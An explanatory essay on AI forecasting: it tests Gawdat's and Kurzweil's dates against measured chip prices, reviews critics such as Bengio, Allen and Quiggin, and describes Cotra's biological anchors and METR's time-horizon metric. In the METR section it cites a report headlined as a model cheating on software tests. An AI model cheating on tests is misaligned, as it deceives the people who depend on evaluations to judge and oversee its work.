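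But it's easy to arrive at 2049 in other ways. It is twenty years after 2029. Gawdat also talked about the power of AI doubling every year in his interview with Thought Economics. Thirty yearly doublings starting in 2019, shortly before he wrote the book, would give a billionfold increase by 2049, while starting in 2029 would give only a millionfold increase. He probably took the year from Kurzweil, whose work he clearly knew, but the match alone doesn't prove it.

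The factor of a billion may come partly from quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems faster than ordinary computers can. Shortform reports that Gawdat expects quantum computing to make AI billions of times smarter than people. He told Thought Economics that Google's quantum processor, Sycamore, took 200 seconds to solve a mathematical problem that would take the fastest conventional computer around 10,000 years. That is about 1.6 billion times faster. The similarity to his factor could easily be a coincidence, and a speedup on one problem doesn't imply the same speedup in thinking.

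### How Gawdat's dates have moved

Gawdat's dates have changed several times since the book came out. In a 2023 interview with the podcaster Steven Bartlett, transcribed by The Singju Post as *Ex-Google Officer Finally Speaks Out On The Dangers Of AI!*, he says the book predicts that machines will be a billion times smarter than us by 2045. In 2022 he had attributed that year to Kurzweil, so he seems to treat 2045 and 2049 as interchangeable.

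In the same interview he revised the opening scene of *Scary Smart*, in which he and the reader sit by a campfire in 2055, either hiding from the machines or enjoying the free time the machines have given them. He now thought 2037 would be "a very pivotal moment".

He also moved his date for human-level AI earlier. In September 2023, according to Yle's *Entinen Google-pomo*, he expected AGI by 2027 and called that fairly conservative. By August 2025 he expected it no later than 2026, as he told Bartlett in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025). According to the podcast's description of his next appearance, carried by Black Country Radio (2026) in June 2026, he would reveal why AGI "has already arrived".

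Infobae's *Mo Gawdat, exejecutivo de Google, advierte* (2026) reports that he told an audience in October 2026 that within twelve months the smartest being on the planet would no longer be a human. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that AGI had already arrived, because in 2025 he had described AGI as better than humans at everything. He seems to have started using "AGI" to mean something weaker.

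He also moved the billionfold date to 2037, basing it on his claim that AI's capability doubles about every 5.7 months. Libertatea's *Avertismentul unui fost director Google* reports the same figures but credits the Spanish newspaper El Confidencial, so it may not be independent confirmation.

The new date doesn't follow from the new doubling time. A billionfold lead takes about thirty doublings, which at 5.7 months each is fourteen years and three months. If AI had matched people in October 2026, it would be only about 13 million times ahead by the end of 2037 and would not be a billion times ahead until early 2041. To be a billion times ahead by the end of 2037, it would have to have matched people in 2023, three years before he said it was about to.

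Kurzweil's short list of milestones also includes 2037, as the year when one cent buys the capacity of a human brain. That makes it a little more likely that Gawdat took both of his years from the list. But one brain for a cent is only 100,000 brains for $1,000, so this milestone doesn't support a billionfold gap in 2037.

Gawdat may have good reasons to expect AI sooner than he did in 2021, since it has improved very quickly. But changing the starting date or the doubling time should move the final date by a calculable amount, and his final dates don't follow this arithmetic. He told Bartlett in 2025 that "anyone that tells you they can predict the future is arrogant", and it is sensible to apply that warning to his own dates.

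### What "a billion times smarter" could mean

To say that one thing is a billion times another, you need a scale with a true zero and equal units. Length has both, so a road can be a billion times as long as a pin. Intelligence has no agreed scale of this kind, as Infobae points out in its report on Gawdat's 2037 forecast.

Gawdat has used IQ as such a scale, but an IQ score shows only where somebody stands relative to other people. In the 2023 interview he put ChatGPT's IQ at 155 and Einstein's at 160, and said that if the next version were ten times smarter, it would have an IQ of 1,600. The average IQ is 100, and on most tests every 15 points is one standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread. A score of 1,600 would be a hundred standard deviations above average. The cleverest of eight billion people would be expected to score about 195 on the same scale, so no test could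 measure an IQ of 1,600, let alone one of 160 billion.

The figures for how much AI adds to its users' intelligence are just as imprecise. The podcast description from June 2026 advertised a "400-point IQ boost", but in October Gawdat estimated 45 to 50 points, according to Infobae.

Computing speed, by contrast, has a true zero and equal units. If Gawdat's claim is only about hardware, it roughly matches Kurzweil's formula. Under that formula, the amount of computing that $1,000 buys grows about 117 million times between 2029 and 2049, and reaches a billionfold increase in 2051.

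A post on the blog of Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, argues that computing has already improved ten-billion-fold, which was a big deal but didn't fundamentally change human existence. The effects on society were more gradual, because people don't value computing power for its own sake and each doubling helps less with the things they do value. A doubling might help researchers find new drugs, for example, but it doesn't double people's health.

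This comparison isn't decisive, because most of those computers ran programs that people had written, and a machine that could think for itself might use the same hardware much better. Still, it shows why you can't infer how large the result will be from the size of the computer.

Gawdat's comparison of a fly with Einstein vividly conveys that people would have no idea what the machines were doing, but it doesn't fit a ratio of a billion to one. Kurzweil puts the human brain at about 10¹¹ neurons, and a billionth of that is 100. A fly with 100 neurons would hardly be able to see. Even 10,000 neurons, a low figure for a real fly, would reduce the ratio to ten million to one.

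Neuron counts also don't reflect the reason for choosing Einstein. He had about as many neurons as anyone else, so by this measure the fly is about as far behind an average person as it is behind him. He differed from other physicists in what his brain did with its neurons, and nobody knows how to express that difference as a multiple.

### Bengio's reply

Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), was responding to headlines based on Gawdat's forecasts. He said that AI researchers have no consensus on how fast the field will advance and that there is "no scientific basis for making such predictions". Research can stall for a long time, as attempts to unify the fundamental forces of physics have, or speed up after a breakthrough, as AI did with deep learning. He thought readers should be warier of predictions that seemed more precise, and compared announcing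 an exact date for superintelligence to the prophecies of Nostradamus.

Bengio also questioned Gawdat's credentials, describing him as a former "office manager at Google". Gawdat was a chief business officer, a more senior role, but a job title doesn't determine whether a forecast is right. Bengio argued more convincingly that the question is too hard to rest on any one person's opinion, even that of an expert AI researcher.

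Kurzweil could answer that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but their combined effect on the price of computing has been quite regular for a century. That is a fair defence of the human-race calculation. It doesn't help with Gawdat's claim, because there is no century-long chart of machine intelligence to extend, and the stalls and leaps Bengio describes happen in the research needed to turn hardware into intelligence.

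Bengio saw no reason why people couldn't build machines at least as smart as themselves, since the brain is proof that this level of intelligence is possible. He was also confident that machines could be smarter than people, because they would have more data and memory and could lack some human biases. But he doubted that they could be "wildly more intelligent".

One reason he gave is that many computational problems run into "an exponential wall of difficulty". For example, a computer might find the best combination of items from a list by checking every possibility. Each extra item doubles the number of combinations, so a computer that can just manage 50 items needs thirty doublings in speed, or about a billion times the speed, to manage 80.

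A cleverer method can sometimes avoid checking everything, and many useful problems don't have this structure. Bengio's argument therefore doesn't set a limit on machine intelligence, and he says nobody has discovered its limits yet. But the argument does show that a machine with a billion times a brain's computing power could be only modestly better at some of the problems people most want it to solve.

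## Does the computing argument behind the dates hold?

The computing argument only partly holds. At the end of 2025, $1,000 bought roughly a thousandth of the computing that Kurzweil's formula gives for that date, and the calculation no longer yields 2049 once this is corrected. The 2029 forecast holds up better, because the companies that build AI spend billions of dollars on chips rather than $1,000, and they found a way to produce capable software without first working out how the brain works.

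### What $1,000 really buys

For the start of 2026, Kurzweil's formula gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ calculations per second (cps) for $1,000.

For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, divided the total performance of the AI chips sold by what buyers paid, in constant 2025 dollars. By the end of 2025, a dollar bought about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second. This unit is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on, so one operation on 16-bit numbers counts as sixteen bit-operations. $1,000 therefore bought the equivalent of about 8.8 × 10¹³ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for AI work.

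The formula's figure is about 1,300 times higher. Kurzweil's curve passed 8.8 × 10¹³ in 2016, so the chips of late 2025 are nearly ten years behind it.

The size of the gap depends on the number format, because chips can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit numbers, which widens the gap. Counting each bit as a separate calculation is the most favorable method for the chips, and they still fall short by a factor of 80. The table's row for Nvidia's H200 divides Epoch AI's listed 32-bit speed for the chip by Epoch's 2025 price of $26,000.

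| Chip and way of counting | Operations per second for $1,000 | How many times higher the formula is |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI chip, counting every bit | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 80 |
| Google's TPU v6e, 16-bit | 2.3 × 10¹⁴ | 490 |
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 1,300 |
| Nvidia's H200, 32-bit | 2.6 × 10¹² | 43,000 |

All these figures are theoretical peaks, and chips run slower in practice. The figures also leave out the cost of the rest of the server. Google's chip looks especially cheap because Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while most other buyers also pay for Nvidia's large profit margin.

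Removing the hundredfold discount that Kurzweil assumed for very simple calculations would shrink the gap from 1,300 to 13. This defence is weak because the measured prices already include most of whatever discount there is. He expected the discount to come from specialized hardware, and AI chips are specialized hardware that does vast amounts of simple arithmetic. Inflation since 2005 accounts for less than a factor of two.

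Kurzweil's own newer figures are also far below the formula's. Honigmann's review of *The Singularity is Nearer* in *The Spectator* reports that a dollar bought around 12 million computations per second in 2005 and around 48 billion in 2024. The formula gives 49 million for 2005, the year Kurzweil published it, which is about four times too high. For 2024, when he published the sequel, it gives 23 trillion, which is nearly 500 times too high.

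When Kurzweil's book came out, the economist John Quiggin (2005), in *Singularity draft review*, made the simpler assumption that chip speed and memory would keep doubling every two years. That gives a thousandfold increase over twenty years, while Kurzweil's formula gives a millionfold increase. Honigmann's two figures differ by a factor of 4,000, which is much closer to Quiggin's estimate than to Kurzweil's.

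In 2017, Kurzweil told an audience at the Council on Foreign Relations that computing was "exactly where it should be" on a projection he had made in 1981. He may have been right about that projection, but by then the 2005 formula greatly overestimated how much computing a dollar could buy. Epoch's figures for Nvidia's P100 chip, launched in 2016, imply that $1,000 then bought about 2.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per second, less than a twentieth of what the formula gives for that year.

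### The acceleration stopped

Computing has kept getting cheaper exponentially, as Kurzweil predicted, but his claim that the exponential growth would keep speeding up has failed. His formula gives a doubling time of ten and a half months for 2026. Epoch measured growth of 49% a year, which is a doubling about every twenty months.

Epoch's trend covers only three years. Performance per dollar grew by 6% a year until mid-2024, then by roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. Epoch gives a range of 1.4 to 2.3 years for the doubling time. But a longer comparison supports the middle of that range. Nvidia's 2025 GB300 chip is about 37 times more cost-effective than its 2016 P100, or one doubling every 21 months.

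Kurzweil's longest series has a similar average doubling time. In a March 2025 talk, transcribed in *Ray Kurzweil* (2025), he said that the amount of computation people get for the same price had increased 75 quadrillion times since 1939. That's about 56 doublings in 86 years, or one every eighteen months. The current doubling time is about the same as that average, and perhaps a little longer. It should be far below the average if it had been shrinking throughout the period.

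At the measured rate, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ cps, the capacity Kurzweil assigns to the human race, in about 2094, or between 2082 and 2118 across Epoch's range. Getting there from 8.8 × 10¹³ cps takes about forty more doublings. To fit them in by 2049, chips would have to double their performance per dollar every seven months. Even if chips had kept up with Kurzweil's curve until the end of 2025 and only then slowed to the measured rate, the date would be 2077.

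The single-brain milestone is delayed much less. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ cps in 2023. At the measured rate, it will do so in about 2038, still nine years after the date by which he expects human-level AI.

### Spending has risen much faster than prices have fallen

Companies trying to build human-level AI have increased their budgets very quickly. Epoch's table lists spending on AI chips of about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a sixteenfold increase after inflation. Performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5 over the same period, so the computing power that companies bought each quarter rose about fortyfold.

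Higher spending accounted for four of those doublings, and more computing power per dollar accounted for little more than one. Together they doubled the computing power on sale about every six months. Kurzweil's curve does not reach that rate until well after 2049.

Honigmann cites research by Epoch for the claim that AI "improves by a factor of just more than four every year". Epoch's figure is for growth in training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, and doesn't measure how good leading models are. Cheaper hardware, at 49% a year, explains only a small part of this fourfold increase. Developers got the rest by buying more chips and running them for longer.

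Epoch AI said in an older analysis that better price-performance led to the rapid growth of training runs and was therefore a central contributor to recent progress in AI. That is compatible with the newer figures, since companies would probably not have spent billions on chips that provided too little computing power for the money. But in recent years, most of the growth has come from larger budgets.

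Kurzweil included rising spending in the model behind his formula but gave it far too little weight. His fitted curve leaves room for spending to grow by only about 1.2% a year, while spending on AI chips has been multiplying by about 2.7 a year. This faster growth has partly made up for his mistake about prices.

Rising spending can't make up for slow gains in price-performance for long. In the last quarter of 2025, companies were buying AI chips at a rate of $240 billion a year. If that rate kept growing 2.7-fold each year, it would reach about $13 trillion at the end of 2029, more than a tenth of what the world now produces in a year. The chips bought in a year would match the capacity of the human race in 2032, the year Kurzweil expected for that milestone, but they would cost around $135 trillion, more than the world's current annual output. Long before then, growth in chip spending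 would have to slow to roughly the growth rate of the economy, and growth in total computing would fall back towards the much slower pace of price-performance.

Quiggin considered how far the spending could go using the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a lower price. If the elasticity for computation is greater than one, total spending on it rises as its price falls, and computing makes up a growing share of the economy. If it is less than one, computing becomes almost free and the rest of the economy carries on as before. Growth stays at its usual rate of around 3% a year only if the elasticity is very close to one.

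He illustrated the first possibility with communications. Productivity had grown 4 or 5% a year for decades, but around 1990 progress jumped to about 70% a year in the kinds of communication that people could digitize. A few years of that across the whole economy, he wrote, "would make most current economic calculations irrelevant". But in 2005 he thought the elasticity was only slightly above one, and he pointed out that progress outside computing had been very slow. For example, the average American was spending more time in the car than a generation earlier. He wasn't convinced that the singularity was near, though he refused to rule out an enormous acceleration.

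Quiggin saw little need to change the review when he reposted it in 2012 as *Singularity review repost*. He republished it in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin 2026), whose subtitle compares superhuman AI to fusion power, always twenty years away. The following month, in *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he applied the elasticity argument to the AI boom. He expects AI to take over the economy if superintelligent agents become real. He expects most of the money invested in giant data centres to be lost if AI transforms only some fields, such as coding and mathematics. He found the second outcome "a bit more plausible", but added that no one can tell for sure.

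Epoch's figures are weaker evidence against him than they first seem. The price of a unit of AI computing fell by 60% between early 2023 and the end of 2025, while the quantity sold rose fortyfold, which corresponds to an elasticity of about four. But that calculation assumes that buyers were responding only to the price. They were also betting that AI would become much more valuable, and would probably have bought many more chips even if prices hadn't fallen. The real test is whether the data centres' customers will eventually pay enough to cover the costs, which chip sales can't show.

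### How much does the brain estimate matter?

If Kurzweil was wrong about the price of computing, his dates might still hold, provided he also overestimated the brain's computing power. In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith compared four ways to estimate how much computing power would match the brain. Researchers can count the signals passing between neurons and estimate how much computation each one represents. They can scale up from a part of the brain whose job a computer already does, as Moravec did with the retina. They can also use the brain's energy consumption to set a physical upper limit, or base an estimate on how much information the brain can move around. The methods measure different things, and none produces a single dependable number.

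Even within the first method, the answer depends on how much biological detail matters. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* gets Kurzweil's higher estimate of 10¹⁹ cps by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second at each connection and 1,000 calculations per signal. The last factor is the most doubtful. If one calculation is enough to represent a signal crossing a connection, the same method gives 10¹⁶ cps. Nobody knows which of a neuron's chemical and electrical details contribute to thought and which only keep the cell alive.

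The table shows how the hardware date changes across a range of estimates. The lowest estimate, 10¹³, is in the middle of the range that *Brain limits* obtained from the retina. The third column starts from the measured price at the end of 2025 and applies a doubling time of 1.7 years both forward and backward in time.

| Brain's capacity, per second | Year $1,000 buys it on Kurzweil's curve | Year at the measured rate | Price in AI chips at the end of 2025 |
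|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 2013 | 2021 | $114 |
| 10¹⁶ | 2023 | 2038 | $114,000 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2032 | 2055 | $114 million |

A millionfold difference in estimates of the brain's computing power shifts the date by about 18 years on Kurzweil's curve, but by 34 years at the measured rate of growth. His confidence that the estimate hardly matters therefore depends on an acceleration in computing growth that didn't happen.

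But the costs in the last column make the dispute look less important for 2029. A large AI company can afford the hardware for even the highest estimate, and the hardware for the middle one costs about as much as an expensive car. By the same calculation, 10¹⁶ cps cost roughly $4 million in 2016. If Kurzweil's main estimate is right, developers have had enough hardware to match a brain for at least a decade, and they have not built human-level AI with it.

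One reason is that Kurzweil's figure describes a brain that has already learned everything it needs. A brain running at 10¹⁶ cps performs about 6 × 10²⁴ calculations in its first twenty years. To do that many in three months, a developer would need eighty times as much hardware, or about $9 million worth, even if every chip ran at its theoretical peak. That is still affordable, and many newer forecasts start from a similar estimate of the computing needed for training. But this estimate makes the very optimistic assumption that a machine can learn as much from each calculation as a child does.

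### The complexity brake

The other reason is software. In 2011, Microsoft's co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that the singularity wasn't near, because nobody knew how to write the programs it required. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or create something equivalent to a brain from scratch. Allen and Greaves didn't expect any of these to succeed by 2045.

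Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As researchers study a natural system more closely, they usually need more specialized knowledge to describe it and have to keep expanding their theories. Each advance makes the next one harder, which is the reverse of Kurzweil's law. In the extracts reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they also say that breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted", and cite neuroscience, nuclear fusion and cancer research as fields where progress is irregular.

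They thought better scanners wouldn't release the brake. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlighted their argument that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy isn't enough to simulate its flight, because you also need to know how all the parts work together. They argued that the same is true of a complete map of the brain's connections.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, had made a similar objection nearly ten years earlier. In Sawyer and McCarthy (2002), in *The Reality Club*, he agreed that human-level AI would come and would revolutionize society, but he objected to dating it because reaching it would require fundamental conceptual advances. He wrote that it might take five years or 500, though he doubted it would take 500. He was also disappointed that Kurzweil was making "cheerleading predictions" without working on the technical problems himself.

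Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that Allen and Greaves were exaggerating the brain's complexity. He argued that the instructions for growing a brain have to fit into the genome, which is much too small to describe every connection separately. Much of the brain must therefore consist of similar patterns repeated a huge number of times, and researchers need to understand the patterns, not every copy.

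This is a good argument about the brain a baby is born with. An adult's brain also contains what the person has learned, none of which is in the genome. So a fairly short set of instructions might be enough to build something that can learn, but it would then have to be taught.

AI Impacts thinks the central disagreement is about how fast the relevant understanding of the brain grows, and says that settling it would require better measures of progress in neuroscience. One rough measure is the size of the largest nervous system whose wiring biologists have fully mapped. They published the wiring of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and of an adult fruit fly with about 140,000 in 2024. That is nearly nine doublings in 38 years, or about one every four years, while Kurzweil was counting on yearly doublings in brain scanning.

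A human brain has 10¹¹ neurons, more than nineteen further doublings from the fly's. At Kurzweil's pace, biologists would finish mapping the human brain in about 2043, and at the pace from worm to fly they would finish early in the next century. Two data points are a very poor basis for a trend, and biologists may speed up a great deal now that computers do much of the tracing. But Kurzweil expected scanners to be able to scan a whole human brain by 2020 to 2025, and that did not happen, so Allen and Greaves were right about the progress of brain science.

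### Training instead of copying

They were wrong about why it mattered. "Without having a scientifically deep understanding of cognition," they wrote, "we can't create the software". Without that understanding, developers have since created software that converses fluently, writes programs and solves difficult mathematical problems.

They did it by training large neural networks on data. A language model starts with random connection strengths. A training program gives it a piece of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts all the strengths slightly to make the correct word more likely. As the program repeats this over a huge collection of text, the model picks up grammar, facts and some ability to reason, because these all help predict the next word. The developers write only the learning procedure, which is quite short, and they often can't explain how the finished network does what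 it does.

This belongs to the third of the three routes, creating something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows people who need to understand a system before they can build it, but it has much less effect on people who can build one by trial and error and study it afterwards. Early flight is a fair comparison, since engineers got aeroplanes into the air without being able to simulate a bird.

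Kurzweil's 2011 reply fits this history better than his 2005 plan does. A short program that produces a complicated mind after a lot of learning is close to what he said about the genome. Brain scanning, the centre of the 2005 plan, contributed very little to today's AI. Neural networks owe their basic design to a simplified model of the neuron, but that model dates from the 1940s, long before the scanners he was counting on existed.

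It is less clear whether training will produce human-level AI. In Quiggin's second scenario, AI transforms coding and mathematics but leaves most other fields largely unchanged. We would expect this if training worked best where a computer can check the answers. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it's much harder to tell whether a machine has given good advice to a grieving friend, so it's harder to train one to do it. Allen and Greaves could still be right that human-level AI needs some further insight, in which case McCarthy's objection to dates would also stand.

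Software progress can at least be measured now, as it couldn't be in 2005. *The Price of Progress* (2025) tracked the cost of running language models on standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. For frontier models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Hardware price declines at Epoch's rate would cut it by only about a third, so most of the fall must have come from better algorithms and from economic forces such as competition between suppliers. Kurzweil assumed these gains but never measured them.

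However, doing last year's work for a tenth of the money doesn't mean that the best model is ten times as capable, or that anyone knows how to use the savings to produce more intelligence. Quiggin raised this problem in 2005 with the example of weather forecasting, where each equal improvement in the forecast requires multiplying the computing power. If thinking is like weather forecasting, exponential growth in computing will produce steady progress in intelligence, at a pace people can follow. Kurzweil's calculation for 2045 depends on a billionfold increase in computing being a profound break with the past, but on this view it could amount to thirty modest steps, one for each doubling.

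### Do exponential trends flatten into S-curves?

Even if more computing reliably produced more intelligence, the growth in computing could stop. doc.surf lists the physicist Theodore Modis and Gordon Moore, whose law Kurzweil was generalizing, among the people who dispute the plausibility of a singularity. Modis argues that natural growth follows an S-curve, in which a quantity rises almost exponentially at first, slows halfway to its ceiling, and then levels off. Populations and sales of new products grow like this. He thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the lower half of an S-curve for a curve that goes up forever.

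In the simplest S-curve, the growth rate at any moment is the starting rate multiplied by the fraction of the ceiling that is still unused:

growth rate = r × (1 − y/K)

Here y is the present level, K is the ceiling and r is the rate at which the quantity would grow if there were no ceiling. When y is 1% of K, the growth rate is 99% of r, and nobody could distinguish that from exponential growth using figures as uneven as Epoch's. Yet the ceiling is then fewer than seven doublings away, or about eleven years at the measured pace of chip improvement.

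That makes the objection difficult to answer and equally difficult to use, since anyone who forecasts a ceiling needs some evidence of where it is. Someone looking only at figures up to mid-2024 might have announced that AI chips were levelling off, just before their performance per dollar started to double in a year. Quiggin reported in 2005 that the industry's plans allowed for an increase in computing power of perhaps only 100-fold, and that transistors were due to become smaller than atoms within about fifteen years. Performance per dollar has since risen by a factor of thousands.

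Kurzweil expects new technologies to keep replacing those that level off, though he accepts that there must eventually be a limit. In the appendix to *The Singularity Is Near*, he works through equations in which knowledge becomes infinite on a particular date, and rejects them because matter and energy appear to be finite. But he thinks the limit is very far away. In the discussion under Quiggin's review, a commenter named Tyler Emerson cited the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that a one-kilogram computer could in principle reach about 10⁵⁰ cps, which is far more than 10²⁶.

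Physical limits like Lloyd's show only that the laws of nature permit such a computer, not that anyone can manufacture it, let alone sell it for $1,000. The relevant limit for a forecast is what engineers can make and customers can afford. Some of the recent gains clearly can't continue. According to Epoch AI, chip makers improved performance partly by introducing shorter number formats for AI, on top of an underlying growth in speed of 36% a year. Going from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8 speeds up the arithmetic each time, but formats can't keep getting shorter because a number needs at least one bit.

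The three-dimensional circuits that Kurzweil expected to take over by 2019 are also late. The industry has instead stayed with silicon, using specialized designs and new ways of packing chips together. These have kept the doublings coming about every twenty months but have not sped them up.

The S-curve objection is weak against the 2029 forecast, because that date is only two or three doublings away and developers can get closer to human-level AI by spending more. It is much stronger against the 2049 forecast, which requires forty doublings from the chips of late 2025. All the improvement in computing since 1939 amounts to about 56 doublings.

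### The right date for the wrong reasons

In his March 2025 talk, Kurzweil said that he used his data on the price of computing in 1999 to predict that computers would reach human-level intelligence by 2029. If an AI passes his test that year, it will be only weak evidence for the method, though he will presumably count it as a success. The steps that were supposed to lead to 2029 have mostly failed, since a thousand dollars did not buy the computing capacity of a brain by 2023 and neuroscientists did not supply the software.

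Human-level AI could arrive by 2029 even if the computing argument is wrong. The first forecast would then be correct, but that would be no reason to trust the 2049 date for a singularity, which rests on the same argument.

The comparison is a little unfair to Kurzweil. He also believed, more generally, that AI advances as computing becomes more plentiful, and the success of large models trained on enormous numbers of chips is good evidence for that. McCarthy was waiting for conceptual advances, but a surprising amount of the progress came from using more hardware on ideas that were already decades old. Kurzweil deserves credit for this, which is some reason to take his general expectation of rapid progress seriously.

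The general belief doesn't help him choose between 2029 and, say, 2036. To get a date from it, he would need to know how much computing is enough, and his answer was the capacity of a brain. By his own main estimate, developers passed that level years ago. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, it will be because of how much companies spent on training and how quickly they improved their algorithms. His calculation did not include either at close to its real size.

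Kurzweil's 2049 date depends on how much computing $1,000 buys. However much AI companies spend, they can raise that amount only by making chips cheaper.

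## How do newer methods turn compute and task trends into dates?

Like Kurzweil, newer forecasters extend a trend until it reaches a target, but they use trends more closely tied to AI than the price of computing. Ajeya Cotra estimated the computation needed to train a model, and in 2020 she estimated a 50% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2052. Other forecasters extend the trend in the length of software tasks that AI can finish, which gives dates from late 2027 to mid-2030 for tasks that take a person a year. In November 2026, a group that builds on this trend concluded that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027.

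### Biological anchors

Cotra wrote *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* for Open Philanthropy, which also published Carlsmith's report on the brain. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, summarizes her work in *Forecasting transformative AI*, on his blog Cold Takes. He calls AI "transformative" if it is powerful enough to bring about "a new, qualitatively different future", and he has in mind AI that can do all the human work needed to speed up science and technology.

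Kurzweil estimated how much computing it takes to run a brain, while Cotra estimated the far larger amount it takes to train a machine that can do what a brain does. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains that her framework treats compute as a key bottleneck. If you know how much computation the training needs, you can estimate when somebody will be able to pay for it.

She didn't settle on one amount. Her lowest anchor is a human lifetime. A brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second for about thirty years, or a billion seconds, gets through 10²⁴ operations. Her highest anchor assumes that training has to repeat the work of evolution, and it adds up the activity of every animal nervous system there has ever been, which comes to about 10⁴¹ operations. Most of her probability went to anchors in between, which combine a network of roughly the brain's size with what researchers know about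 training networks. These multiply three numbers:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

The middle number is how long a model must act before its performance can be scored. A next-word prediction can be scored almost at once, while the work of running a company might take years to score. Suppose the network performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and needs 10¹³ examples. If each example lasts a second, training takes 10²⁹ operations, and if each lasts an hour, it takes 3,600 times as many. Nobody knew which length was closer to what transformative AI would need, so Cotra spread her probability across the whole range.

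She then projected how much computation a developer could afford each year. She expected the number of operations a dollar buys to double about every two and a half years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to double every two years until it hit a limit set by the size of the economy, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed every two to three years. Together these trends amount to about 1.3 doublings a year, or a factor of ten every 2.6 years. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the probability she gave to the required computation being affordable by that year.

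These rates show why the estimated dates vary so widely. Choosing one-hour examples instead of one-second examples moves the date by nine years. The lifetime and evolution anchors are 17 orders of magnitude apart, a gap that takes 44 years to close if spending keeps growing and about 70 if it doesn't.

According to Astral Codex Ten's review, *Biological Anchors*, Cotra's report gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. These figures imply a chance of less than 10% by 2029, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI. In her 2022 post *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and gave roughly a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050.

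### The argument over brain-based dates

Eliezer Yudkowsky criticized the report in his 2021 essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*. He agreed that someone would eventually build human-level AI, but thought people almost never correctly predict when an invention will arrive until it is about two years away, and often not even then.

He objected that the brain's computation is very weak evidence of how much a machine that works differently would need. Engineers who don't know how to build AI might waste any amount of computing, and engineers with a better idea might need far less than the brain-based figure. He also pointed out that Cotra's proposal used about ten trillion times the computation of the single brain on which earlier forecasters had relied, and a figure that can vary that much does little to constrain a forecast.

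Yudkowsky expected AI sooner than Cotra did, though he gave few numbers. Astral Codex Ten mentions his even-odds bet with the economist Bryan Caplan on 2030, but adds that Yudkowsky wasn't being totally serious.

Karnofsky answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique was aimed at assumptions the report explicitly didn't make about how developers would build transformative AI and how directly the report's compute estimates translate into a date. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, also on Cold Takes, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had raised with him but said he still found the method useful for putting limits on a forecast, even if it can't pick a year. For example, if developers could already afford the computation of a human lifetime, and could afford that of evolution within about a century, it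 would be odd to feel sure that AI was several centuries away.

That is a reasonable defence, but most readers remembered 2052, which now looks too late. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls an AGI date in the 2050s no longer plausible and says current discussion ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra was right about a lot, including the value of scaling up models and the boom that followed, and her projections for spending and chip prices were close. But she expected algorithms to improve much more slowly than they did.

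That one error makes a large difference to the date. If algorithms had halved the computation needed every eight months instead of every two and a half years, the three trends would add up to 2.4 doublings a year instead of 1.3. The progress Cotra expected between 2020 and 2052 would then be complete by about 2037.

Yudkowsky was right that better ideas would make the forecast date too late. He was less right that the method was useless, because its error was in a part that researchers can measure and correct. The estimate of how much compute human-level AI requires remains a weakness. It still spans seventeen orders of magnitude after all the corrections, and improving the trend lines does not narrow it.

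### How METR measures a time horizon

The other methods start from what AI can already do rather than from the brain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains the approach of METR, the AI evaluation group where she now works. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert would take to complete it. For example, training a simple classifier takes an expert about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

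METR gives a model a large set of these tasks and records which ones it completes. It then fits an S-shaped curve to the results, so that the chance of success p falls as the human time t gets longer:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here b sets how steeply the curve falls and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the length of task that the model completes half the time. With a horizon of 12 hours and a b of 1, the model would succeed at 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks.

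A 12-hour horizon means that the AI succeeds at half of the tasks, mostly in software, that would take a person 12 hours. People often misread the 12 hours as the time the AI spends working, which may be much shorter, or take the result to mean that the AI can do everything a person does in a day and a half at work.

An AI that fails half the time can still be very useful if somebody can easily check its work and run it again, but a forecast of when AI could work unsupervised needs to use a much higher success rate. In the example above, the horizon is three hours at a success rate of 80% and about seven minutes at 99%.

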